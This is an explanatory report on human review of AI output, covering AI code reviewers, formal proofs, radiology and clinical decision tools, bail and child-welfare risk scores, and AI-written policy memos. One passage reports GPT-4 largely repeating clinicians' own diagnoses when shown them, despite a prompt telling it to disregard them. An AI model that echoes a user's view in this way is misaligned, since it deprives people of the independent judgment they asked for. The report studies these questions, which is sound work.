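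An AI reviewer's verdict can be less informative than its comments. Shen and colleagues asked three Claude models to review 90 patches for Django, a widely used tool for building websites. All had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong by the researchers' stricter standard and 35 were correct. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering.

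| Model | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 of 55 | 25 of 55 | 2 of 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36 of 55 | 27 of 55 | 3 of 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 of 55 | 28 of 55 | 4 of 35 |

Even at high effort, the models accepted about half of the wrong patches. They rejected few correct ones, so a reviewer learns more from a rejection than from an acceptance. If one patch in six were wrong, roughly the rate for Django patches that pass the original tests, about two thirds of the patches Opus rejects at high effort would be wrong. Of those it accepts, 91% would be correct, compared with 83% without review.

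Across all models and settings, 290 reviews accepted a wrong patch. In 111 of them, the model described the defect that made the patch wrong, and in another 64 it described part of the defect. A programmer who reads only "pass" or "fail" would miss these warnings.

Accepting such a patch was not always a mistake. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original task may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, and the model may have noticed that behaviour and reasonably decided it was outside the task. Where the task clearly did require it, Opus at high effort accepted only one of six wrong patches, though six cases are too few for a reliable rate. Language models classified both the comments and the requirements, and no person checked the classification of the comments. Still, a programmer should read what the AI reviewer found and decide for herself whether it matters,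 since that depends on what the software is for.

Other AI reviewers err in the opposite direction. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test using 65 defects planted in the pipeline's own software. Automated checks missed 47 of them. Different models caught between 31 and 46 of these 47, but also rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 sound changes. The researchers chose GPT-5.6 Sol, which caught the most defects and rejected the most sound changes. If one change in ten were defective, only about 16% of its rejections would be right. That would be far below the break-even point for overriding, but here a rejection only sends the change back for another attempt. Frequent false alarms are acceptable if a second attempt takes little work and a missed defect would do serious harm, provided that people don't start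 to ignore the alarms.

### How many defects people catch

Controlled measurements of human reviewers are rarer. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed short programs containing planted defects, ranging from faulty logic to duplicated code. They found a median of 50% of the defects both when working alone and when starting from a review written by GPT-4, although GPT-4 had already listed 42% on average. When they started from GPT-4's review, they kept most of its comments and added few of the planted defects it had missed.

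The AI review seems to have directed developers' attention. Those who worked alone commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who began with GPT-4's review. In a third condition, developers received a review that listed every planted defect and were told that an AI had written it. Their final reviews usually included all the planted defects, because they kept what they were given.

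In this experiment, the final review was about as good as the review people saw first. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a better AI reviewer would presumably have improved the final review. But people who mostly confirm an agent's comments add little to them. As with the CT tool's markings, a reviewer can avoid this by writing down her own concerns before reading the agent's.

### Labels of AI use and seniority

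Reviewers also see who wrote a change and whether the author used AI. An AI label could be a useful cue if AI-written code had more defects, but it could also bias a reviewer who can read the code itself. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9% of 239 practitioners said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones. If they still had doubts, 43.9% would block an AI-written change and 19.4% would block a human-written one.

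People don't necessarily act as they say they do. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 engineers at Microsoft rated four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether the code's description mentioned AI use and whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer. Mentioning AI had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author. The experiment with 385 developers also found no clear effect from labelling revisions as human-written or AI-written.

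These results don't directly contradict the survey, which covered changes that an AI had largely written, whereas the changes at Microsoft had human authors who used AI as a tool. Nearly all of the Microsoft engineers also used AI to write code. An earlier study at a Chinese technology company, which Butler and colleagues discuss, found that reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, but the lower ratings came from reviewers who had not adopted AI.

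Engineers did respond to the seniority label, rating identical code as less readable, less secure and of lower quality when they thought a junior colleague had written it. A reviewer who can read the code should judge it directly, even though seniority may well predict quality across a whole company. The bias had no measurable effect on how many comments the engineers wrote, so it may distort opinions of junior programmers more than it changes which defects reviewers find.

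### From checking the code to checking the specification

Tests are the most common independent check on code, but they can only sample the possible inputs, while a mathematical proof can cover all of them. For the refund program, someone might write the specification (an exact statement of what the program must do) "the refund never exceeds the amount the customer paid". A proof would establish this for every possible order, including orders with combinations of discounts that nobody had thought of.

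Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with Theorem. For some libraries, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found, because code that has a bug can't be proven free of it.

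Once a proof shows that the code meets the specification, the reviewer has to check whether the specification describes what she wants. A program that never refunds anything would meet the specification above, because it never pays back more than the customer paid. She would have to add that a customer who returns everything gets back the full price paid, and then decide how to handle delivery charges, gift cards and partial returns. These decisions depend on the same knowledge of the shop that made her useful as a reader of the code.

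A reviewer must also notice what a proof doesn't cover. One proof in Anthropic's project concerns a library for RISC-V, a type of computer chip. It shows that single-threaded test programs (ones that do one thing at a time) built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This rules out a common source of security holes. It doesn't show that the programs calculate the right answers, or that they are safe with larger inputs or when several processes run at once.

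If an agent writes the specification, the code and the proof, a person most needs to read the specification, which is often much shorter than the code and so takes less time to review. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues held a similar view about tests. He was willing to treat the code as a black box, but only if people reviewed the tests and took full responsibility for them. Neither approach helps with requirements that nobody can state exactly, such as whether the next programmer will understand the code, so someone still has to read the code to check those.

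## Reviewing medical recommendations

A clinician may judge thousands of similar cases, but often she never finds out the right answer, which makes it harder to learn where an AI tool goes wrong. If she sends a patient home because an AI tool has reported no bleed on his CT scan, she will hear of a mistake only if he comes back, and he may go to another hospital. Some findings have no conclusive test. Feedback can also take years. Breast screening programmes, for example, judge their accuracy partly by interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due.

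Some of the doctor's mistakes are also more serious than others, and she may have information from the patient's history or from examining him that the tool lacks. This is the usual argument for letting doctors override AI. A large experiment with radiologists measured how much a patient's history helps them and how well they combine their own reading with a model's.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

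Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 patients. The researchers showed them the X-ray alone, with an AI model's predictions, with the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both the predictions and the history.

For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The two broad findings in the main analysis were cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Accuracy here means agreement with the average judgment of five chest specialists who had seen the patient's history. The main results also held under several other definitions of the right answer.

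The AI model, CheXpert, used only the image. Given one patient with a finding and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the correct patient 85% of the time, which made it more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Combining its predictions with the radiologists' in the best possible way would have reached 88%.

Clinical history brought the radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the specialists' verdicts. When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, they moved their probabilities 18% closer to the AI's and took about 4% longer per patient, but their probabilities did not improve significantly on average.

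Average accuracy did not change because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a finding a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave a probability in the middle range. The AI's prediction also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but it harmed the accuracy of those who had been confident, usually correctly, that nothing was wrong. New information should not make people less accurate on average if they weigh it correctly, so the radiologists must have been combining the AI's readings with their own badly.

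### Two errors in combining the readings

To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues compared what the same radiologist said about the same patient with and without the AI. They described the change with an equation:

log odds with the AI = *b* × log strength of the AI's evidence + *d* × log odds without the AI

A radiologist who correctly combines the AI's evidence with her own has *b* = *d* = 1, and from the AI she counts only what it adds to her own reading. In the best-fitting version, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight compared with their own. They also showed the correlation neglect described earlier, treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own reading although both came from the same X-ray.

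An invented example shows how the two errors combine. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 20%. The AI also gives 20%, based on the same shadow. Its prediction adds no new information, so she should stay at 20%. If she treats it as independent evidence, she will go up to about 23%, even if she gives it only a quarter of full weight (taking *d* as 1). Now suppose the AI instead gives 1%, because of details she missed. With the same quarter weight, her estimate falls only to about 12%, whereas full weight would lower it to about 2%.

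Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone whose only error is giving the AI too little weight still gains from its help, because any change it makes to her decision is in the right direction. But if she also double-counts evidence that she and the AI share, the AI's help can make her decision worse. By their estimate, this happened in 22.5% of the assessments, and in those the AI's help made the radiologists less accurate.

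The researchers had not registered this model of the errors in advance, and other models might fit equally well. But they measured the loss of accuracy with uncertain predictions directly in the experiment, so that result does not depend on the equation.

### Dividing the cases

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's reading with their own, a hospital may do better to use only one of the two for each case. Agarwal and colleagues calculated, for each level of the AI's prediction, whether a case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, it was more accurate alone than a radiologist with its help. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better without its prediction than with it. Showing a radiologist the prediction was the best choice in few cases.

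The division also depends on what a missed diagnosis costs. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should be involved in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, they should see the prediction far more often, so good training could change this conclusion.

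CheXpert dates from 2019, and a newer system used in a different way has done better. In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, 105,934 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists, which is the standard method, or with AI support. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

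HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports a main result of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. That is about 11 fewer cases among some 53,000 women, and the trial's formal conclusion was that AI support was no worse. The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate* summarises earlier analyses, which found that screening with AI support detected 29% more cancers with no more false alarms and 44% less reading work.

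MASAI shows that radiologists can work well with AI markings, so the chest X-ray result does not count against AI assistance in general. The trial tested the markings together with the AI's sorting of cases, so the sorting may have contributed as much to the trial's success as the markings did. The trial had no group in which the AI read alone.

### Planted errors

Some researchers insert errors into AI advice to measure how often doctors catch them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one such trial, conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ordinary references. For half of the physicians, the recommendations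 contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points in each. Participants could ignore the advice, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% used it.

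Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

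Planted errors are good evidence of how far doctors rely on wrong advice, but not of how often ordinary advice is wrong. A model that made such errors in 5% of cases would lower the trained physicians' average score by about 1.4 points (5% of 28), and its good advice in the other 95% might raise it by more than that. The Pakistani trial can't show whether it would, because both groups had ChatGPT. A model's own errors may also occur in different cases from the ones researchers choose.

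### A model's own errors

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors that a model made by itself. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw answers from an assistant using Llama 4, an open-weight model, with the passages it cited. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the assistant's answer, then kept or changed their own answers.

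The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The assistant tended to make errors on questions that the physicians also found hard. The published counts imply that the physicians' first answers were wrong in 48% of the cases the assistant got wrong, compared with 27% of those it got right. In about half of the assistant's errors, the physicians would therefore still have been wrong if they had kept their first answer.

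The table covers the cases in which either the physician's first answer or the assistant's was right, but not both.

| Physician's view of the cited passages | Only the assistant was right | Physician switched to its answer | Only the physician was right | Physician kept her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 121 | 93 (77%) | 23 | 8 (35%) |
| None supports it | 50 | 17 (34%) | 25 | 23 (92%) |

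A citation that seemed to support the assistant's answer made physicians much more willing to follow it, whether the answer was right or wrong. Apparent support did have some validity as a cue, since in these disagreements the assistant was right 84% of the time with it and 67% of the time without it. But because 67% is well above half, even physicians who found no support would have done better, on average, to switch to the assistant's answer than to keep their own. By rejecting unsupported answers, the physicians kept 23 right answers of their own and 33 wrong ones.

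Accepting every answer would have given the physicians a score of 87.5%. This doesn't mean physicians should stop checking sources, since the experiment counted all errors equally and allowed only two responses. In practice, a physician who finds no support for a recommendation can look the question up or ask a colleague. The 23 and 25 cases in which only the physician was right are also few, and the researchers did not vary citation quality experimentally.

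### Physicians and language models compared

Several other studies have compared physicians, language models and the two together. The first three rows of the table come from a list in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*. The fourth is from Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, and the last is from the dermatology experiment.

| Task, model and year of publication | Physicians alone | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
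|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment decisions, GPT-4 (2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Difficult published cases, PaLM 2 (2025) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Diagnosis, customised GPT-4 (2026) | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Dermatology questions, Llama 4 with sources (2026) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

In every row, physicians did better with the model than without it, and the model alone scored at least slightly higher still. Some of the differences could be due to chance, including the one between 85% and 87%. Newer comparisons mostly leave out the middle column. In a 2026 study of 76 emergency patients, OpenAI's o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for physicians. All these models are well behind the best ones available in December 2026.

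The first and fourth rows used the same written cases, so the difference between 76% and 82–85% suggests that the way people work with a model matters. Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case, compare its view with the clinician's, and criticise both. Some of the 70 clinicians saw GPT-4's analysis before answering, and others answered first. The two groups' overall scores did not differ significantly.

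When clinicians diagnosed a case first and entered their diagnoses along with it, GPT-4's own list included all of those diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when GPT-4 answered first. This happened even though the prompt instructed it to disregard the clinician's view. A clinician who wants an independent second opinion should therefore keep her own diagnosis out of the model's input.

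Written cases also favour the models because someone has already questioned and examined the patient and picked out the relevant findings, so the physician knows nothing about the patient that the model doesn't. These studies compare how well people and models interpret the same evidence, and largely leave out the private information that might justify an override.

### A trial in Kenyan clinics

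*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, tested a model on real patients. The study randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) in 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without a tool based on GPT-4o. The tool read the officers' notes during the consultation and issued a red alert if it classified anything in them as wrong or harmful.

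Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, failure was estimated to be less likely with the tool, but the difference could be due to chance. Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations and approved of the diagnosis and treatment plan more often when the officer had used the tool.

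The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officers' response justified in 28.4% of cases. Unlike the physicians who accepted planted errors, these officers seem to have erred mainly by rejecting good advice. Some may have had unrecorded reasons, such as a patient being unable to afford a test.

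### The argument against physician overrides

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (August 2026), Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue from such results that AI alone will probably soon outperform physicians, even those who use AI, at gathering information, diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. Once a model is consistently better than physicians, they say, having physicians correct it is likely to make care worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

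The break-even condition supports the logic of this argument, since overrides become harder to justify as models improve. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports two further reasons from the essay: people, especially experts, often reject algorithmic advice even when told it is more accurate, and physicians who rely on AI may lose the skill to correct it.

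The essay's evidence is weaker than its reasoning. Most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, as Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge. In one study they cite, an AI system found the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, but the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The essay also relies on the 2024 review of people working with AI, which included few experiments with feedback. Two of the co-authors have financial interests in medical AI. One runs the company Curai Health, and the other has invested in it and in OpenAI.

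In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji replies that doing better on measurable steps of care does not always make patients healthier. He cites the Kenyan trial, in which documentation improved but treatment failure did not. This is a good reason to test AI on patients' outcomes before removing physicians, but it does not show that physicians' overrides help. Overrides would also have to be tested on patients' outcomes.

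Defenders of physicians also argue that doctors have context the AI lacks. The radiology experiment supports them, since clinical history improved accuracy and CheXpert did not have it. But a hospital could give a newer model the same history, as the Kenyan clinics did with their notes. The physician would then have an advantage only in what nobody has recorded, such as how a patient looks and moves, or what he says only when asked a second time.

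As epocrates points out, regulation and liability currently assume a supervising human. That is a reason to make someone responsible for a model's mistakes, but not to have a physician change its recommendations case by case. If she can't tell its good recommendations from its bad ones, her approval gives patients little protection. Axios reports a proposal by Emanuel, Alon Bergman and Robert Wachter to license autonomous medical AI much as states license doctors, which would assign responsibility without requiring a physician to approve each decision.

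The reply that appeals to patients' goals is stronger, because it holds however accurate diagnosis becomes. Suppose a model recommends an operation for an 88-year-old woman, having correctly found that it offers her the best chance of living another five years. She would rather avoid weeks in hospital and accepts the risk of dying sooner. Her physician should not follow the recommendation, although the model has made no factual mistake. A model can also ask patients what they want, and may come to do it well, but the choice still belongs to the patient.

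### When a physician should override

A patient's informed refusal is the clearest case for an override in medicine. It is decisive, the physician can confirm it by asking, and the model may not have that information. Facts from the history or examination justify an override less often, because most of them change a probability but aren't decisive. If the model accepts text, the physician can add the missing fact and run it again. She should leave out her own conclusion so that the model does not repeat that conclusion. If the model accepts only images, she has to account for the fact herself or consult someone.

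A physician may also override the model because she is more accurate on some kinds of case, but to know this she needs a record of how both have performed on them. The radiologists were more accurate than CheXpert when its predictions were uncertain, but another tool may have a different weakness, or none that its users can exploit. When a hospital has found such a weakness, it should send those cases to a physician who has not seen the model's answer, which avoids the errors people make when they combine that answer with their own judgment.

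A doctor can be justified in overriding a model that is probably right if one kind of error is worse than the other. The radiologists' decisions implied that they considered a missed finding about twice as bad as a false alarm. On that view, a patient needs follow-up once the probability of disease exceeds one third, whatever the model recommends.

When a model has a better record than the physician on similar cases and was given the same facts, disagreeing with its recommendation or finding a citation unconvincing is not enough reason to override it. The physician should look for a test that could show which answer is right, or ask a colleague who has seen neither answer.

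## Reviewing recommendations in public policy

Public officials review two kinds of AI output. A bail judge or a child-welfare worker sees a risk score for one person before making a decision about them, much as a clinician does with a scan. A civil servant may receive a policy analysis, such as an AI-written memo recommending that a council merge three village schools. Judges see thousands of similar defendants, and researchers can check many of their decisions against what happened later, whereas a council merges its schools only once.

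### Bail decisions at equal release rates

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic U.S. city between 2016 and 2020. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. For each defendant, they saw risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. A simple points system produced the scores from facts such as the defendant's age and earlier arrests. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

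Comparing judges by the misconduct of the people they release would confuse skill with strictness, since a strict judge may see less misconduct just because she releases fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared her result with that of releasing the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who overrode the algorithm only because she was stricter than its designers would match its result exactly, so a judge's result could differ only if she ranked the defendants differently.

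A harder problem is that nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released, and the algorithm would have released some of them. The researchers could estimate this because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. Suppose, hypothetically, that one judge releases 80% of the defendants whose scores are low enough for the algorithm to release, and 12% of those she releases commit misconduct. Another judge releases 90% of the same group, and the misconduct rate is 13%. Extending the trend gives an estimate of 14% for releasing the whole group, as the algorithm would. In the real data, many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers did not have to extend the trend very far.

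Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than the estimate for the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than a random choice of whom to release, but that figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

The algorithm that beat most of the judges was a simple rule that added up points for each risk factor. Angelova and colleagues also tried a complex machine-learning model on the same facts. It lowered misconduct by only another 0.4 points on average, although the share of judges who did worse than the model rose to 95%.

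### What the better judges knew

The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify the best 10% reliably. The researchers classed judges as "high-skill" unless they were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm, so this group probably includes some who were worse.

High-skill judges overrode the algorithm about as often as other judges, and at the same risk scores. They also responded in nearly the same way to the facts that the algorithm used. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which judges were high-skill, but former police officers were less likely to be.

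Angelova and colleagues modeled each group's decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. Like most of Goldberg's clinicians, the weaker judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, so their departures from their usual practice mainly added noise. The high-skill judges did better than their model, which suggests that they had useful information that the algorithm lacked.

Some of this information was in the report that judges read before the hearing. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or with an address in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people about whom court staff had noted a specific danger, and both of those facts did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, high-skill judges reported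 giving more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less to race.

The less skilled judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. After they heard a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The high-skill judges' rate barely changed.

Part of the high-skill judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set for release. They more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol treatment. If these measures prevent misconduct, a judge who orders them will get better results than the algorithm even if she is no better at telling who is dangerous.

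Bail judges may often use something like take-the-best. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites an experiment in which a rule with only two factors best explained the decisions of 75.5% of participants. Such a rule can work well, but a judge who checks first for the defendant's address will do worse than one who checks first for a documented threat to a witness.

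A randomised trial of a different risk score gave less support for using the algorithm. According to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), seeing the score did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with either the score or a language model would have made them less accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the score recommended cash bail unnecessarily often. It may therefore have done worse partly because its threshold was strict, and comparing it with judges at equal release rates would remove that effect. Still, the two results together mean that a court can't assume its tool is more accurate than its judges because another city's was.

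### Corrections at a hotline and a university

Workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of neglect or abuse the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. The score reflects the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home or receive another report about the same child. For reports with the highest risk of removal, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

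A software fault then caused some database queries to return zeros, so the tool displayed wrong scores. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether workers simply followed the displayed score. When that score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times those of comparable cases with the same correct score and no display error. Once investigated, these cases also had 2.8 times the odds of leading to services for the family or a reopened case.

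The fault did not occur at random, so these families may have been at higher risk than even the correct score indicated. The result therefore can't show exactly how well workers corrected the error, but it shows that they relied on more than the score. They could hear the caller and look up the original records, which the fault had not changed. Many had also done the job before the tool existed, and newer staff might have noticed less.

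The one hint of overreliance came from 41 cases in which the tool wrongly indicated that workers needed a supervisor's approval to close the case. Workers seem to have investigated too many of these cases, since a smaller share than usual led to services, but 41 cases are too few for a firm conclusion. The approval step may have made following the tool easier than overriding it.

College advisers have more time to gather information that an algorithm lacks. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) analysed records from a randomised trial at Georgia State University, where five specially trained advisers used an early-warning system and regular meetings to help students stay on course. After six years, the programme had raised the graduation rate by 7%. Georgia State was the only one of eleven participating institutions with clear gains. The trial tested the whole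 programme, so it doesn't show how much the advisers' judgment contributed.

Schechtman and colleagues examined that judgment by adapting a test that Alur and colleagues had applied to emergency doctors. They checked whether the help students received was related to their later results in ways that an algorithm's data could not explain. Five of the 20 kinds of help advisers could choose from passed the test, though with that many kinds, one or two might have passed by chance. The five made up about two thirds of all the advisers' interventions. The advisers' notes mention money problems, career plans and personal circumstances.

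Passing the test also doesn't prove the help worked. Suppose an adviser recommends career counselling whenever a student says he is about to drop out. Those students will drop out more often than similar students, so the recommendation is related to the outcome even if counselling has no effect. The researchers call the test necessary but not sufficient for expertise.

Only the bail study measured whether people did better than the algorithm. The other two show only that people used information it lacked. Many bail judges did badly, perhaps because they generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Hotline workers, by contrast, could consult full records, and advisers held 5,269 meetings. An official who has asked a question and got an answer that bears on the outcome has a better reason to override than one who reads the same form as the algorithm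 and feels differently about it. Few such answers are as decisive as a broken leg, so even a relevant one may justify another phone call more often than an override.

Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which private facts matter, and telling them regularly about the characteristics of released defendants who later misbehaved. Judges would need the same information about released defendants who behaved well, or they could mistake a characteristic that is common among all defendants for a sign of risk.

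### Why policy analysis is harder to review

Suppose the memo on the village schools predicts that a merger would save £400,000 a year without harming exam results. The council will not know the exam results for several years, and by then a new curriculum or head teacher may have changed them too. It will also never see how the pupils would have done in the old schools. The bail researchers faced a similar gap, but they could fill it because other judges had released similar defendants. The council has no comparable set of villages assigned at random to keep their schools.

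The official also sees too few cases to learn from. The bail judges had an average of about 600 cases each, which was still too few to rate most of them individually. Someone who reviews ten policy memos a year will not build a useful record of her own overrides even over a whole career. Without that feedback, she has little reason to trust her intuition about which memos are wrong. But the model has no record on such memos either, so she can't defer to it based on past results.

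She can judge the recommendation better if she asks for predictions that can be checked later, such as how many pupils will enrol in the merged school in its first September. The best AI systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters on well-defined questions about real events, which is a reason to take such predictions seriously. That forecasting record is weaker evidence that an AI is right about the effects of the merger itself.

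### Rejecting a goal

A council can accept every number in the memo and still reject its recommendation because of how it values children's time. Suppose that the merger would make 300 children each travel 40 minutes longer on 190 school days a year. That adds up to 38,000 hours, so the merger saves about £10.50 for each extra hour of travel. If nothing else matters, the council should merge the schools only if it values an hour of a child's time at less than that.

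| Objection | What it disputes | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Parents will choose a school in the next town, so the savings will be smaller | A prediction | Results of earlier mergers, or a better forecasting record than the model's |
| The road between the villages floods every winter | A fact that the model may have lacked | The highway department's records |
| Small children should not travel that long to save this much money | A goal | The authority to set the council's priorities |

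Only the objection about parents' choices requires the official to predict better than the model, and the break-even condition for overriding applies fully to it. Acting on the objection about travel requires the authority to set priorities, which belongs to the elected councillors. A civil servant who thinks the memo gives too little weight to children's time should therefore tell them.

People may disguise a disagreement about goals as one about facts, even to themselves. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that judges' ideology can distort how they evaluate evidence. An official can guard against this by asking whether she would still reject the memo if its predictions were correct. If she would, her objection is about goals, and she should present it that way.

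A risk score also reflects choices about goals. Someone has to decide how high a risk justifies detention, and that depends on how bad it is to detain a harmless person compared with releasing a dangerous one. The bail study could treat disagreements with the algorithm as tests of prediction because the law gave judges a single goal. Sentencing judges may also consider retribution and deterrence, so a sentence that departs from a risk score is not necessarily a prediction error.

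At the same overall rate of investigation, the hotline's tool alone would have selected 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of other reports. When workers made the decisions, the figures were 62% and 53%. The county may prefer the smaller gap, even if that means investigating some families with lower scores. The scores can't determine how much weight the county should give each aim.

### AI judgment on research proposals

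Nobody can look up which of two research proposals is better, and the same is true of policy memos. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge AI safety research proposals. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points out of five and the researchers felt strongly confident.

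The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would score 50%. Another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, and almost all the models were statistically close to chance.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. A reviewer should therefore not assume that a model that does well at other tasks can also tell which of two plans is more worthwhile. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

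The test measures agreement with experts, not whether the research would have succeeded. Even the experts agreed only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals and before Baig and colleagues removed the less certain cases. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong also criticized *TASTE* for giving people only about ten minutes per proposal and for using a model that did little reasoning and could not search the web. More time might help both people and the model, but it is unclear which would improve more.

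*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared proposals by AI agents with papers that human researchers went on to publish. Experts who did not know which were which found that the AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected chance of success. This gives readers of AI-written policy memos another reason not to treat good presentation as a sign of a good plan. But policy memos may differ from research proposals, and are probably harder to judge because people disagree about goals.

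### Does required human oversight help?

Many governments allow officials to use algorithms for important decisions only if a person has the final say. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents of this kind. He argues that most research shows people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it creates "a false sense of security" that helps agencies adopt faulty algorithms. When something goes wrong, the agency or the vendor can blame the junior official who approved the decision.

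Green wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, instead of simply removing the human reviewer. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public reviewed the justification and a democratic body approved it.

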